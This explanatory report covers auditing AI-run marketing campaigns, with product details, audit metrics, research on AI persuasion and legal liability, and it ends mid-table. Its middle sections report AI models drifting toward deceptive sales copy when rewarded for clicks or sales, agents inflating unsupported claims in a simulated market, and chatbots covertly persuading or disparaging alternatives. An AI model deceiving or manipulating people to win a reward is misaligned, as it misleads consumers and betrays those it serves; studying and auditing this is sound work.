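# Auditing AI-run marketing campaigns when no human reviews individual messages

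## What is an AI-run marketing campaign, and which human checks has it removed?

A marketing campaign is a planned series of messages through which a company, a charity or a political party tries to get people to buy, give or vote. Some messages are paid advertisements on search engines and social networks, and others go directly to a person by email, text message or chat. In an AI-run campaign, AI systems write the messages, choose the recipients and adjust both based on the results, while people set only the goals, the budget and some limits. Organisations are already using or exploring AI for several of these jobs, according to *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator.

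An AI-run campaign can send out thousands or millions of variants, or versions of a message, each of which may go to many people or to just one. Firms ordinarily caught mistakes by having someone read each message before it went out, but they cannot do that with so many. An audit has to catch mistakes by checking the campaign against a set of rules (the law, a platform's policies, the firm's own standards) without anyone reading every message.

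### The same campaign, before and after

A hypothetical maker of electric toothbrushes wants to sell more of them in spring. Before generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or video), its marketing manager wrote a brief that named the product, the buyer, the budget and the main claim. A copywriter turned the brief into a few headlines and a short text, and was the first person to read the message. The manager checked the draft against the brief, and then a lawyer checked its claims. If a headline promised that the brush "removes twice as much plaque", the lawyer asked what the comparison was, requested the study, and added "as a manual brush". For sales abroad, a translator went through every sentence again. Someone at the advertising agency read the finished ads once more while uploading them and entering the audience, such as adults aged 25 to 54 in three cities.

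The campaign then ran with perhaps four variants. After two weeks the team looked at the sales figures, dropped the weakest ad and wrote another, which went through the same people. Small firms skipped some of these steps, and lawyers in a hurry missed things, but the process did guarantee that every variant had at least one human reader, because a human had written it.

In the AI-run version, the company states a goal (online sales), a budget and a country, and uploads product photographs and a product description. The system generates the variants, and the manager may look through a handful of previews. The lawyer can still approve the inputs, such as the plaque claim and a list of forbidden phrases, but not sentences that haven't been written yet. AI also translates the ads, and the system picks the audience and the places where the ads appear, so the translator and the person at the upload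 screen are no longer involved. Once the campaign is live, the system moves money towards the variants that sell and produces more like them, at any hour and without a meeting.

Suppose one of those variants is a shortened headline that omits "as a manual brush". It may well sell better than the accurate headline because it promises more, and the system will then show it more often. The lawyer in the old campaign would have seen the change in a pre-delivery review, a check made before a message reaches anyone. In the new campaign, the first chance to catch it may be a post-hoc review, a check made after the message has started to run.

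### What companies can buy in late 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells its automation under the name Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and assets such as pictures and text, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Meta's software treats a campaign as fully automated only when it meets three conditions. The budget must be set for the campaign as a whole, so that the system can divide it. The audience settings must be loose enough for the system to go beyond them. And the advertiser must not have excluded any placement, such as Messenger or Threads. The system treats the audience the advertiser enters as a suggestion. In practice, only location and minimum age are hard limits.

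AI-run campaigns are now a mainstream way to advertise. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company's end-to-end Advantage+ products were bringing in more than $75 billion a year, a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace. She also said that over 9 million small businesses used at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, though that count may include businesses that used a tool only once, for a minor photo edit.

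Meta reportedly wanted to go further and let brands create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. An advertiser would supply a budget and either a product image or a web address, and the system would make the images, video and text and find the audience. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on an earnings call quoted in 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads That Are Directly Personalized* that the goal was for businesses to give Meta an objective and a bank account and "have the AI system basically figure out everything else".

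By October 2026 Meta had automated the choice of audience, placement and budget, but only some of the creative work. Its automated targeting had been on general sale for years. In June it launched a tool that studies which ads work, generates new ones in the brand's style and tests them, but opened it only to select advertisers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Meta was also still testing a workflow for people to approve creative changes inside the software, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026).

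Meta's autumn announcements extended automation to more of the creative work. Its AI business assistant, which advises advertisers through conversation, had been available to all of them since the spring (EMARKETER, *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*). On 6 October Meta gave the assistant more memory and more ability to act on its own, and began testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and style guidelines (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*). Advertisers can now set up a campaign by conversation and describe an audience in ordinary language (Meio & Mensagem, 2026, *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes*). Another tool produces several versions of one video with different lengths, captions or endings (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*). Together these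 tools come close to the reported goal, though most advertisers still supply material and guide the campaigns.

An advertiser can also put another company's AI in charge. Since July 2026, any developer has been able to connect an AI application to Meta's ad system through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. Levitan and Patel (2026), writing for Meta in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, explain that the connected agent can create, edit and delete campaigns and ads. The account owner can restrict an agent to reading data, or require approval for its actions, which restores human review before a message goes out. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with required approval and relaxing it as confidence grows.

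Google has sold a comparable product, Performance Max, since 2021. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and a set of assets, and Performance Max places ads across Google's services. Amazon also has an ad-writing system.

The evidence is weaker for email and text messages. Levitan and Patel print a testimonial from Bradley Wright of Salesforce, whose software many companies use for marketing emails and texts. He describes a "vision" of AI agents that automate campaign operations and act on audience signals in real time, but a vendor's vision is weak evidence of what its customers have enabled.

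Chat is further along. In June 2026, Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) introduced Business Agent, an AI that answers a firm's customers on WhatsApp. It can recommend products, book appointments and complete sales, and the business sets the conditions for an employee to take over. PPC Land reported that Trendyol, an online retailer, had over 15,000 AI shopping conversations in its first week with the agent in Saudi Arabia. Zuckerberg told investors in July that more than a million businesses were using such agents every week, but that figure mixes very different uses. Meta (2026), in a report on what it calls the agentic economy, treats chatbots that confirm opening hours as the foundation for agents that close sales, though a bot that only gives opening hours does not really run a campaign.

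### Changes after the advertiser has approved the ad

Even an advertiser who reviews every ad before uploading it may not have seen the version that runs. In June 2026 an Instagram ad for REI, an American outdoor retailer, showed a woman beside a bicycle with a second pair of handlebars on the saddle, a missing crank arm and brakes on the wrong side of the wheel. REI had uploaded a real photograph from Van Rysel, the bicycle's maker, which confirmed that the original came from its own shoot and that it had not made the later images, according to TechSpot's *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad*. REI said "Meta auto-enrolled us in an AI personalization tool", and the tool had altered the picture. The ad stayed up for about a week, until mockery on Reddit and Instagram led REI to remove it, according to PPC Land's *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed* (2026).

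REI could have switched the tool off if it had known the tool was on. It had few other options. Since August 2025, Meta has let advertisers list words that its text generator must avoid, but PPC Land found no documented way to lock parts of an image. A separate feature compares how AI-made image variations and the originals perform, but only after people have seen them.

One case cannot show how common such alterations are. This one was also unusually easy to notice, because anyone who has ridden a bicycle could see that the picture was wrong. If a tool had cut the words "as a manual brush" from a toothbrush headline, the change would not have drawn ridicule on Reddit, and the ad might have run for months.

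The landing page, as well as the pictures, can change after sign-off. Meta's *Version 24.0* (2025) documents an optional setting that lets Meta send each customer to the page of the advertiser's website where a purchase seems most likely. If a lawyer approved an ad because its landing page carried the full conditions, some customers may be sent to a different page. Jensen's *AI In Regulated Paid Media* (2026) advises advertisers in regulated industries to audit their Google and Meta settings, because some of them can alter approved creative or expand the audience.

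### From one template to one person

The more finely the system divides a campaign, the less of it a person could still read. At the coarsest scale, the system fills in a template. At their launch in 2022, Meta's automated shopping campaigns tested up to 150 combinations of an advertiser's material. A reviewer spending twenty seconds on each ad could read all 150 in 50 minutes, and could save time by reading just the template and the list of material that fills it.

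At the next scale, each audience segment gets its own variant. 404 Media found Ticketmaster running AI-generated ads in which virtual families supported different sports teams. The team presumably depended on the viewer's location and online activity. The ads shared templates and taglines. A person could still read them all, but would need to know which segment received which ad to judge the campaign.

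At the finest scale, each person gets a different variant. PPC Land reported that Meta planned, for the summer of 2026, to have its sales campaigns assemble an ad for each viewer in real time from a product's title, price, availability and description. A chat agent goes further, because it writes new sentences in reply to whatever the customer has just typed. In both cases the finished message does not exist until it is delivered, so no human can approve it beforehand. Reading a million such messages afterwards, again at twenty seconds each, would take one person about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years.

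Whether outsiders can see the messages matters as much as the number of variants. 404 Media's reporter saw one Ticketmaster ad, then found the rest of the series in Facebook's ad library, a public, searchable ad archive. Emails, texts and WhatsApp chats have no such archive. The recipient sees one message, the firm and its software supplier may keep a log, and a regulator or researcher sees nothing unless one of them shares it. Meta counts more than a billion active threads a day between businesses and customers on its messaging services.

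### What an audit may look for

A campaign message can make a false claim, show a bicycle that nobody sells, or leave out a required warning. A reader who knows the facts and the rules can find these faults in the message itself.

A campaign can also go wrong in how it matches messages to recipients. An ad for a high-interest loan may be lawful and accurate and still do damage if the system has learned to send it to people who have just been looking for help with their debts. This is called harmful targeting, where the harm comes from who receives a message or how the system has tailored it to that person. An auditor may not be able to detect this from the text alone, so they also need information about the recipient and why the system chose that person.

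Other faults appear only across many messages. If the toothbrush company's chat agent tells one customer that only three brushes are left at the sale price, the statement could be true, but if it tells 40,000 customers the same thing on the same afternoon, the statement is false for nearly all of them. Another such fault is delivery skew, in which the delivery system shows an ad to some groups more than others without the advertiser requesting it. For example, a job advertisement may reach mostly men although the employer asked for everyone. An auditor who reads the copies of the ad one at a time will not find the skew, because no single copy contains it.

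### Measuring a campaign and a review

Auditors measure both the campaign and the review that checks it. An impression is one showing of one message to one person. Prevalence is the share of impressions in which the message breaks a given rule. In an example with invented counts, the toothbrush company sends 100,000 messages, each to a different person, and 1,000 of them leave out "as a manual brush". An automated review checks every message and flags those it classifies as breaking the rule.

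| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking messages that the review catches, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that break the rule, is 800 out of 2,780, or about 29%. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable messages that the review wrongly flags, is 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. The percentage of correct decisions is of little use here, because a review that flagged nothing would be correct on 99% of the messages.

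Messages and impressions are equal in number in this example only because each message went to one person. If a campaign has 100 variants and one is false, false variants make up 1% of the total. But if that variant sells well and the system gives it 30% of the impressions, prevalence is 30%. An auditor who counts variants will badly understate how many people saw the false claim, and the error grows each time the system increases that variant's share of impressions.

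Precision also depends on how rare the violations are. If only 100 of the 100,000 messages break the rule, the same review, with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1,998 others, so precision falls to about 4%. A person checking the flags would then read about 26 messages for each real violation, compared with three or four in the first case.

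## Do AI-run campaigns drift towards deceptive or manipulative messages?

An AI-run campaign can drift towards deception without anyone intending it, because exaggerated messages may win more clicks or sales than accurate ones. Researchers have produced this drift in artificial markets, and its size varied greatly between AI models. The tests on live advertising described below measured clicks or other engagement, but not whether the messages were honest.

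*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A campaign can also mislead people without making false statements, for example by rushing them or disparaging the alternatives.

### How selection rewards exaggeration

Suppose the toothbrush company's system starts with two headlines. One promises to remove "twice as much plaque as a manual brush" and gets a click on 2.0% of its impressions. The other leaves out "as a manual brush" and gets 2.4%. Each starts with half the impressions. After every round, the system multiplies each headline's share by its click rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The table shows the misleading headline's share of impressions, first when only clicks count, and then when a review flags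 the headline and the system cuts its score by 25%. All the numbers are invented.

| Round | Only clicks count | 25% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 84% | 28% |
| 20 | 97% | 12% |

The click rates never change and differ by only 0.4 percentage points, yet by round 20 almost everyone sees the misleading headline. A penalty reverses this only if it takes more than a sixth off that headline's score, enough to outweigh the gain from its higher click rate. A 10% penalty would only slow the rise. Real systems use more elaborate rules, but any rule that favours the higher score also shifts views towards the misleading headline.

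Selection can only spread false headlines that already exist, but the AI running the campaign also writes new variants modelled on the winners. It would base the next batch on the version without the comparison, and one of the new headlines might say that the product removes all plaque.

Deceptive messages can carry penalties even without an auditor, because a customer who feels cheated may return the product or complain. But a return may take weeks, while the system counts a click within seconds, and a system that optimises only for clicks doesn't take returns into account.

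### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model is retrained on sales results. They asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon while staying true to the product description. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. They then retrained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. After training, GPT-4o checked pitches for 1,024 new products and flagged the misleading ones.

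After training, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of contests. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the simpler training, and to 2.60% when the model also learned from comments. Qwen's share rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the simpler training, and to 1.27% when it also learned from comments, although its sales barely improved. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a material that was not in the product description.

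These increases are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In the detailed results, the two figures come from different versions of the training. The measurement was also noisy. Three runs of the check on the untrained Llama put the share of misleading pitches between 1.76% and 2.54%, a wider gap than the one between the trained and untrained models.

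The results for other kinds of message were mixed. When the models wrote social media posts to win likes, the share of Qwen's posts containing figures absent from the source article rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, while Llama's share fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%. In election speeches, unsupported figures became more common with both models. On average, that increase disappeared when El and Zou gave the simulated voters short demographic profiles instead of biographies. With demographic profiles, however, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose more steeply, from 2.44% to 3.58%.

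Simulated customers are a rough substitute for real ones. Some had the biographies of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They can't open the box, send the product back or warn a friend, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. Training on simulated customers can still produce copy that real people like better. When 38 participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This doesn't show that they liked the pitches for being misleading, since only a few percent were. The study is good evidence that sales training can increase deception, but it doesn't establish how large the increase would be in a real market.

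Meta has done similar training with real clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta used past ads that differed only in their wording to train a scoring model to predict which wording would get more clicks, then trained AdLlama to write text with high scores. In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%.

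AdLlama's training formula rewards predicted clicks and subtracts points for length and for straying too far from the model's earlier style, but it has no term for accuracy. The test showed that this training increased clicks from real people. Its main results also cover the number of ads and variants that advertisers created, but not whether the text became more misleading. Two features that a fully AI-run campaign lacks probably limited any drift: AdLlama learned from one batch of past data and did not keep learning from its own results, and advertisers chose which suggestions to run.

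### Drift without retraining

A system can also drift when it rewrites its messages based on their results. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from real data tools, programs that fetch information such as Amazon prices or Instagram follower counts. Ten tools competed on each of the two platforms. An AI agent wrote each tool's description. In every round it saw all the current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool, and its only objective was to get its tool picked more often. The researchers neither suggested exaggeration nor asked for honesty in the prompt. They had run every tool beforehand, so they could check each claim.

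With all five production models tested, the descriptions promised more and more, including data that the tools usually failed to return. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the Amazon descriptions, each ended up with an average of 4.7 claims that the agent's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. In the worst case, the descriptions became so alike that buyers could no longer tell good tools from useless ones, and the share of buyers' questions that got an answer fell from 89% to about 30%.

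The buyers in this market were also AI agents, and they saw only the descriptions, without brand names, prices or usage counts. Human shoppers usually have more information. But the sellers worked much as an AI-run campaign does, with current models, real products and repeated feedback. The result suggests that two systems given the same goal can carry very different risks, and that a firm should test how a model behaves as a seller before deploying it.

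### Can readers or instructions stop the drift?

Selecting the messages that work best would remove false ones if people reliably rejected them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 3,996 Americans each talk with an AI model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, but a campaign has little reason to send corrections. People may be better at rejecting false claims about products they can easily test, such as toothbrushes, than about other products or conspiracy theories.

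Telling a model to be honest helps. When Costello and colleagues told models to provide only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the product description, and misleading pitches still became more common with training. An instruction seems to work less well when the system rewards the model for breaking it, so a firm that wants honest messages should build accuracy into the score as well as the prompt.

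### How much tailoring adds

Tailoring a message to its recipient has so far produced small measured gains in persuasiveness. If the gains were much larger, each misleading message would do more harm.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written ads for a newspaper article on Meta's platforms in the UK. They showed women, men, young adults and older adults five variants each: a picture without text, a general ad, and three ads tailored to the group, one by tone, one by theme and one by the details chosen from the article. None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised engagement (likes, comments, shares and saves) overall. Among older adults, tailoring the tone reduced engagement from 19% for the general ad to 14%.

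The test was too small to rule out modest gains. Each variant reached about 480 to 820 people, so gaps of up to roughly five percentage points could arise by chance. Meta's testing tool also lets the delivery system choose who sees each ad within each group, so the comparison isn't a true randomised experiment. The researchers checked every ad for accuracy before running it, so the study can't show whether tailored falsehoods work better than tailored facts.

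In most groups, a tailored ad had the lowest cost per engagement and the best odds in Meta's simulations. A system that allocates money based on those figures could drift towards tailored variants even where people do not respond to them more. The tailored wording also changed who received the ads, which raises the separate problem of harmful targeting.

A larger experiment found a small gain from personalised video ads. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, reports that Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor tested the ads on over 21,000 customers of an Indian online retailer. Some received a WhatsApp video in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a script customised for them, while others received a personalised picture or a generic video. The personalised video's click rate was 9.4% higher than the picture's and 6.5% higher than the generic video's. The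 second figure is the better measure of what tailoring adds, and it is close to the 6.7% that Meta gained from click training. Each customer saw only one ad, so some of the gain may have come from novelty. The marketing team also kept control of what the videos said.

AI-written ads may gain more from being well written than from being tailored. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to compare ads aimed at particular personality traits, and found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written ones (51.1% against 48.9%). In a second study, 800 people compared ads that used general techniques such as citing an authority, pointing to what others do, or stressing scarcity. They preferred the AI-written ads 59.1% of the time, and slightly more often when the ads appealed to authority or to the crowd. Both studies measured stated preferences,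 not purchases, and El Fraihi and colleagues found that such preferences did not reliably predict engagement. An auditor should still note which techniques did well, because a model can easily write phrases like "dentists recommend" and "most families choose", which are misleading unless someone has evidence for them.

### Persuasion by chat

AI has its largest measured persuasive effects in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experts including champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much for charity as the professional canvassers. Its advantage came mainly from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A headline has no room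 for that much information, so the result applies much more to chat agents than to ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI also outperformed standard political campaign advertisements, though some models were more persuasive than others.

In the shopping study *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a set of books as sponsored, then had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from the set.

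| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chat format made little difference by itself, but the instruction to persuade more than doubled the share. With labels, the share fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Only 22% of people who used the persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot was instructed to hide it.

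Outright invention was rare. The models praised and embellished the sponsored books, and described the others briefly and flatly or warned people about them. People's choices were more strongly associated with this poor treatment of the other books than with the praise. An auditor who only fact-checked the sponsored descriptions would miss this. They would also need to compare those descriptions with what the chatbot told people about the alternatives. However, the stakes were low because the books cost at most $10, and it may be easier to influence someone's choice of novel than their choice of mortgage.

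The most reassuring evidence comes from a longer experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy. A single openly persuasive chat moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

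The covert arguments failed partly because they seldom came up. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But frequency doesn't fully explain the failure, since participants whose habits offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet their opinions moved no further. Passing mentions persuade much less than sustained arguments. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

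This result is only partly reassuring about marketing. A general assistant has to wait for a chance to persuade, but a shop's chat agent has one in almost every conversation because customers come to ask about products. The shop's agent also doesn't need to hide that it is selling. Its situation is closer to the book experiment or the single open chat. Velez and colleagues' result applies better to a company that slips a political or commercial message into an assistant people use for other things. Even then, they point out, the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so an auditor could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for changes.

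### How large a risk should an audit plan for?

For short ads, the evidence suggests that the average effect on each recipient is modest. Training on clicks and tailoring each raised click rates by 6% or 7% in relative terms. The harm comes mainly from the number of messages sent. If a campaign sent a million messages with the error rates of El and Zou's Llama model, about 22,800 would be misleading before training on sales and about 26,000 afterwards. An audit that looked only for drift would therefore miss most of the problem, which would exist before training.

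An audit also needs to continue after launch. In the toothbrush example, the misleading headline's share of impressions rose from half to 84% in ten rounds without any new false claim. The drift can be much worse when the system also rewrites its text and the model is prone to overclaiming, as in the *Toolflation* market. A sensible audit would therefore sample messages repeatedly, weight them by impressions, and compare later rounds with earlier ones. Chat agents deserve the closest attention because they have the largest measured effects and their messages are the least visible.

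None of these studies followed a live AI-run campaign through many rounds while measuring both its sales and its honesty. Meta has the ads and click records to do this for its own platforms, but independent researchers generally don't. None of the experiments measured drift in marketing emails or text messages. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the evidence on subtler influence, such as slanted framing or steering people towards an action, as fragmentary demonstrations that it is possible. It also notes that ways to detect and measure such influence are lacking.

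Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI's persuasive power in experiments had carried over to the real world and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but it's weaker evidence for private channels, where outsiders would see few signs even if persuasion were working. Averages can also mislead, because a 6% rise in clicks could mean that everyone responded slightly more or that a small group of easily pressured people responded much more.

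## Who is legally responsible for a message that nobody read?

Suppose the toothbrush company's system drops "as a manual brush" from a headline and shows the result to 200,000 people before anyone looks at the account. The company is as legally responsible for that headline as if its lawyer had approved it. American and European advertising law both judge a message by its likely effect on the people who receive it, whether or not an employee saw it first. The company's knowledge can still affect the penalty, and at least one newer duty applies only to firms that know what their ads contain.

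### Claims and the evidence for them

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an ad is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent. When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so the same sentence can be lawful in one audience segment and deceptive in another.

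Advertisers must also hold a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false and what experts in the field would expect. The toothbrush company has a study comparing its brush with a manual one, which supports the full headline, but it has no evidence for "removes all plaque". If the system writes a headline with that claim, the company breaks the rule the first time the ad is shown, even if a study proves the claim true a month later.

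This duty is hard to meet when a campaign is reviewed only after its messages go out. The review can get an unsupported claim removed sooner, but the violation has already happened. The firm can't read every message in advance, but it can list in advance the claims it has evidence for and restrict the system to them. The list matters more as volume grows. MarTech's *Risks of AI-generated creative* points out that an automated system can repeat one unsupported claim across thousands of ads, emails and chatbot replies. Even an approved list leaves some risk, since the shortened headline began as an approved claim.

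Knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money. For a first deceptive ad that breaks no specific FTC rule, the usual result is an order to stop. Civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, generally require a breach of an earlier order or a knowing violation. To make an individual manager pay, the FTC usually has to show that the manager knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. A manager who sets up a campaign so that nobody reads the messages risks meeting that last test.

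The EU's main law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice closely fit AI-run campaigns. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it, but the hotels broke their contractual promise of exclusivity. The court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader took all the care its profession demands. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that a false statement to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. A chat agent's false reply to one customer can therefore break the law.

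European regulators can demand proof of a factual claim after the ad has run, and treat the claim as false if the trader can't supply it. The directive also covers false statements about availability. If a chat agent tells thousands of customers at once that only three brushes are left, nearly every one of those messages could be unlawful.

In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had said that the customer, Jake Moffatt, could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's own policy page. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812. Because his claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal considered whether the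 airline had taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. A documented audit could therefore help a firm defend itself in a private lawsuit of this kind, but it can't help in the same way against a simple charge of misleading advertising.

### When the platform's own tool writes the ad

REI had never seen the altered bicycle picture that Meta's tool made from its photograph, but the ad ran in REI's name and promoted its goods. Under the ordinary rule, REI would have been the first party held responsible for any misleading claim in the ad. Platforms' terms of service also generally make advertisers responsible for their ads. A contract can settle which company reimburses the other, but it can't remove a regulator's claim against the advertiser.

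An advertising agency may be liable along with the advertiser. The FTC can pursue an agency that actively took part in making a deceptive ad and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. An agency that only typed a goal and a budget into Meta's software did less to make the ad than a copywriter would have, but it probably knew more than its client about which settings let the software rewrite approved text. In the EU, the directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, so it covers agencies.

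American law on AI vendors is less settled, and enforcement has moved in their favour. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of supplying the means of deception. The tool could turn a few words from a user into a customer review full of invented details, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC's order barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service, but in December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, set the order aside. A company that builds a general writing tool now has less reason to fear the FTC than an advertiser that publishes the tool's output.

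In the US, platforms have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from most claims over content that someone else provided, but not over content they helped create. That distinction was easy to apply when advertisers uploaded finished ads. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam ads that used his image. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case at an early stage because Forrest had alleged that Meta's advertising tools helped shape the ads. The decision didn't find Meta liable, but it showed that a platform has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection when its software writes or assembles ads.

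EU law contains a similar limit. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses its protection as a neutral host if it helps sellers by optimising how their offers appear or by promoting them. A platform that writes an ad's headline is doing more than that. EU law also requires regular audits of the largest platforms, but these examine the platform's systems, not the accuracy of an individual advertiser's campaign. An advertiser that wants to share responsibility will need a record of the text it approved, the text that ran and the tool that changed it.

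### Responsibility for the choice of recipients

The advertiser has to answer for how it used people's data to choose them, as well as for the wording. In its November 2026 report on advertising, the ICO concluded that AI agents create no new set of data protection requirements, and that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by letting an agent run the campaign. The ICO had already taken this position in a January report, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and in October the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

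Dividing responsibility between organisations is harder. Data protection law puts most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. In an AI-run campaign, the advertiser sets the goal but the platform's system works out which facts about a person predict a sale, so both may be controllers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that an organisation running a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, even though the organisation received only anonymous statistics. The UK's ICO was gathering evidence until 20 November 2026 on who counts as the controller when AI agents act, for use in a statutory code (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

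The guidance on suppliers is the most useful part of the ICO's advertising report for an auditor. The ICO expects organisations to obtain evidence about data sources, purposes and controls, and not to rely only on a label or a promise in a contract. It also expects them to understand what a system infers about people. If a customer tells the toothbrush company's chat agent that her gums have started to bleed, the system might infer a pregnancy or an illness and use that to choose the next offer. The law restricts health data more tightly than most other data, and the company could be breaking the law even if no message mentions health.

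### A working precedent for reading only some messages

General advertising law forbids false messages but contains little on how a firm should check them. US brokerage firms are subject to more detailed rules on which messages a qualified person must read before use and which that person may review later. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, sorts written messages by the number and type of people who receive them. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines these categories, and *3110. Supervision* contains most of the requirements for later review.

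| Type of message | Who receives it | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves it before use, with some exceptions |
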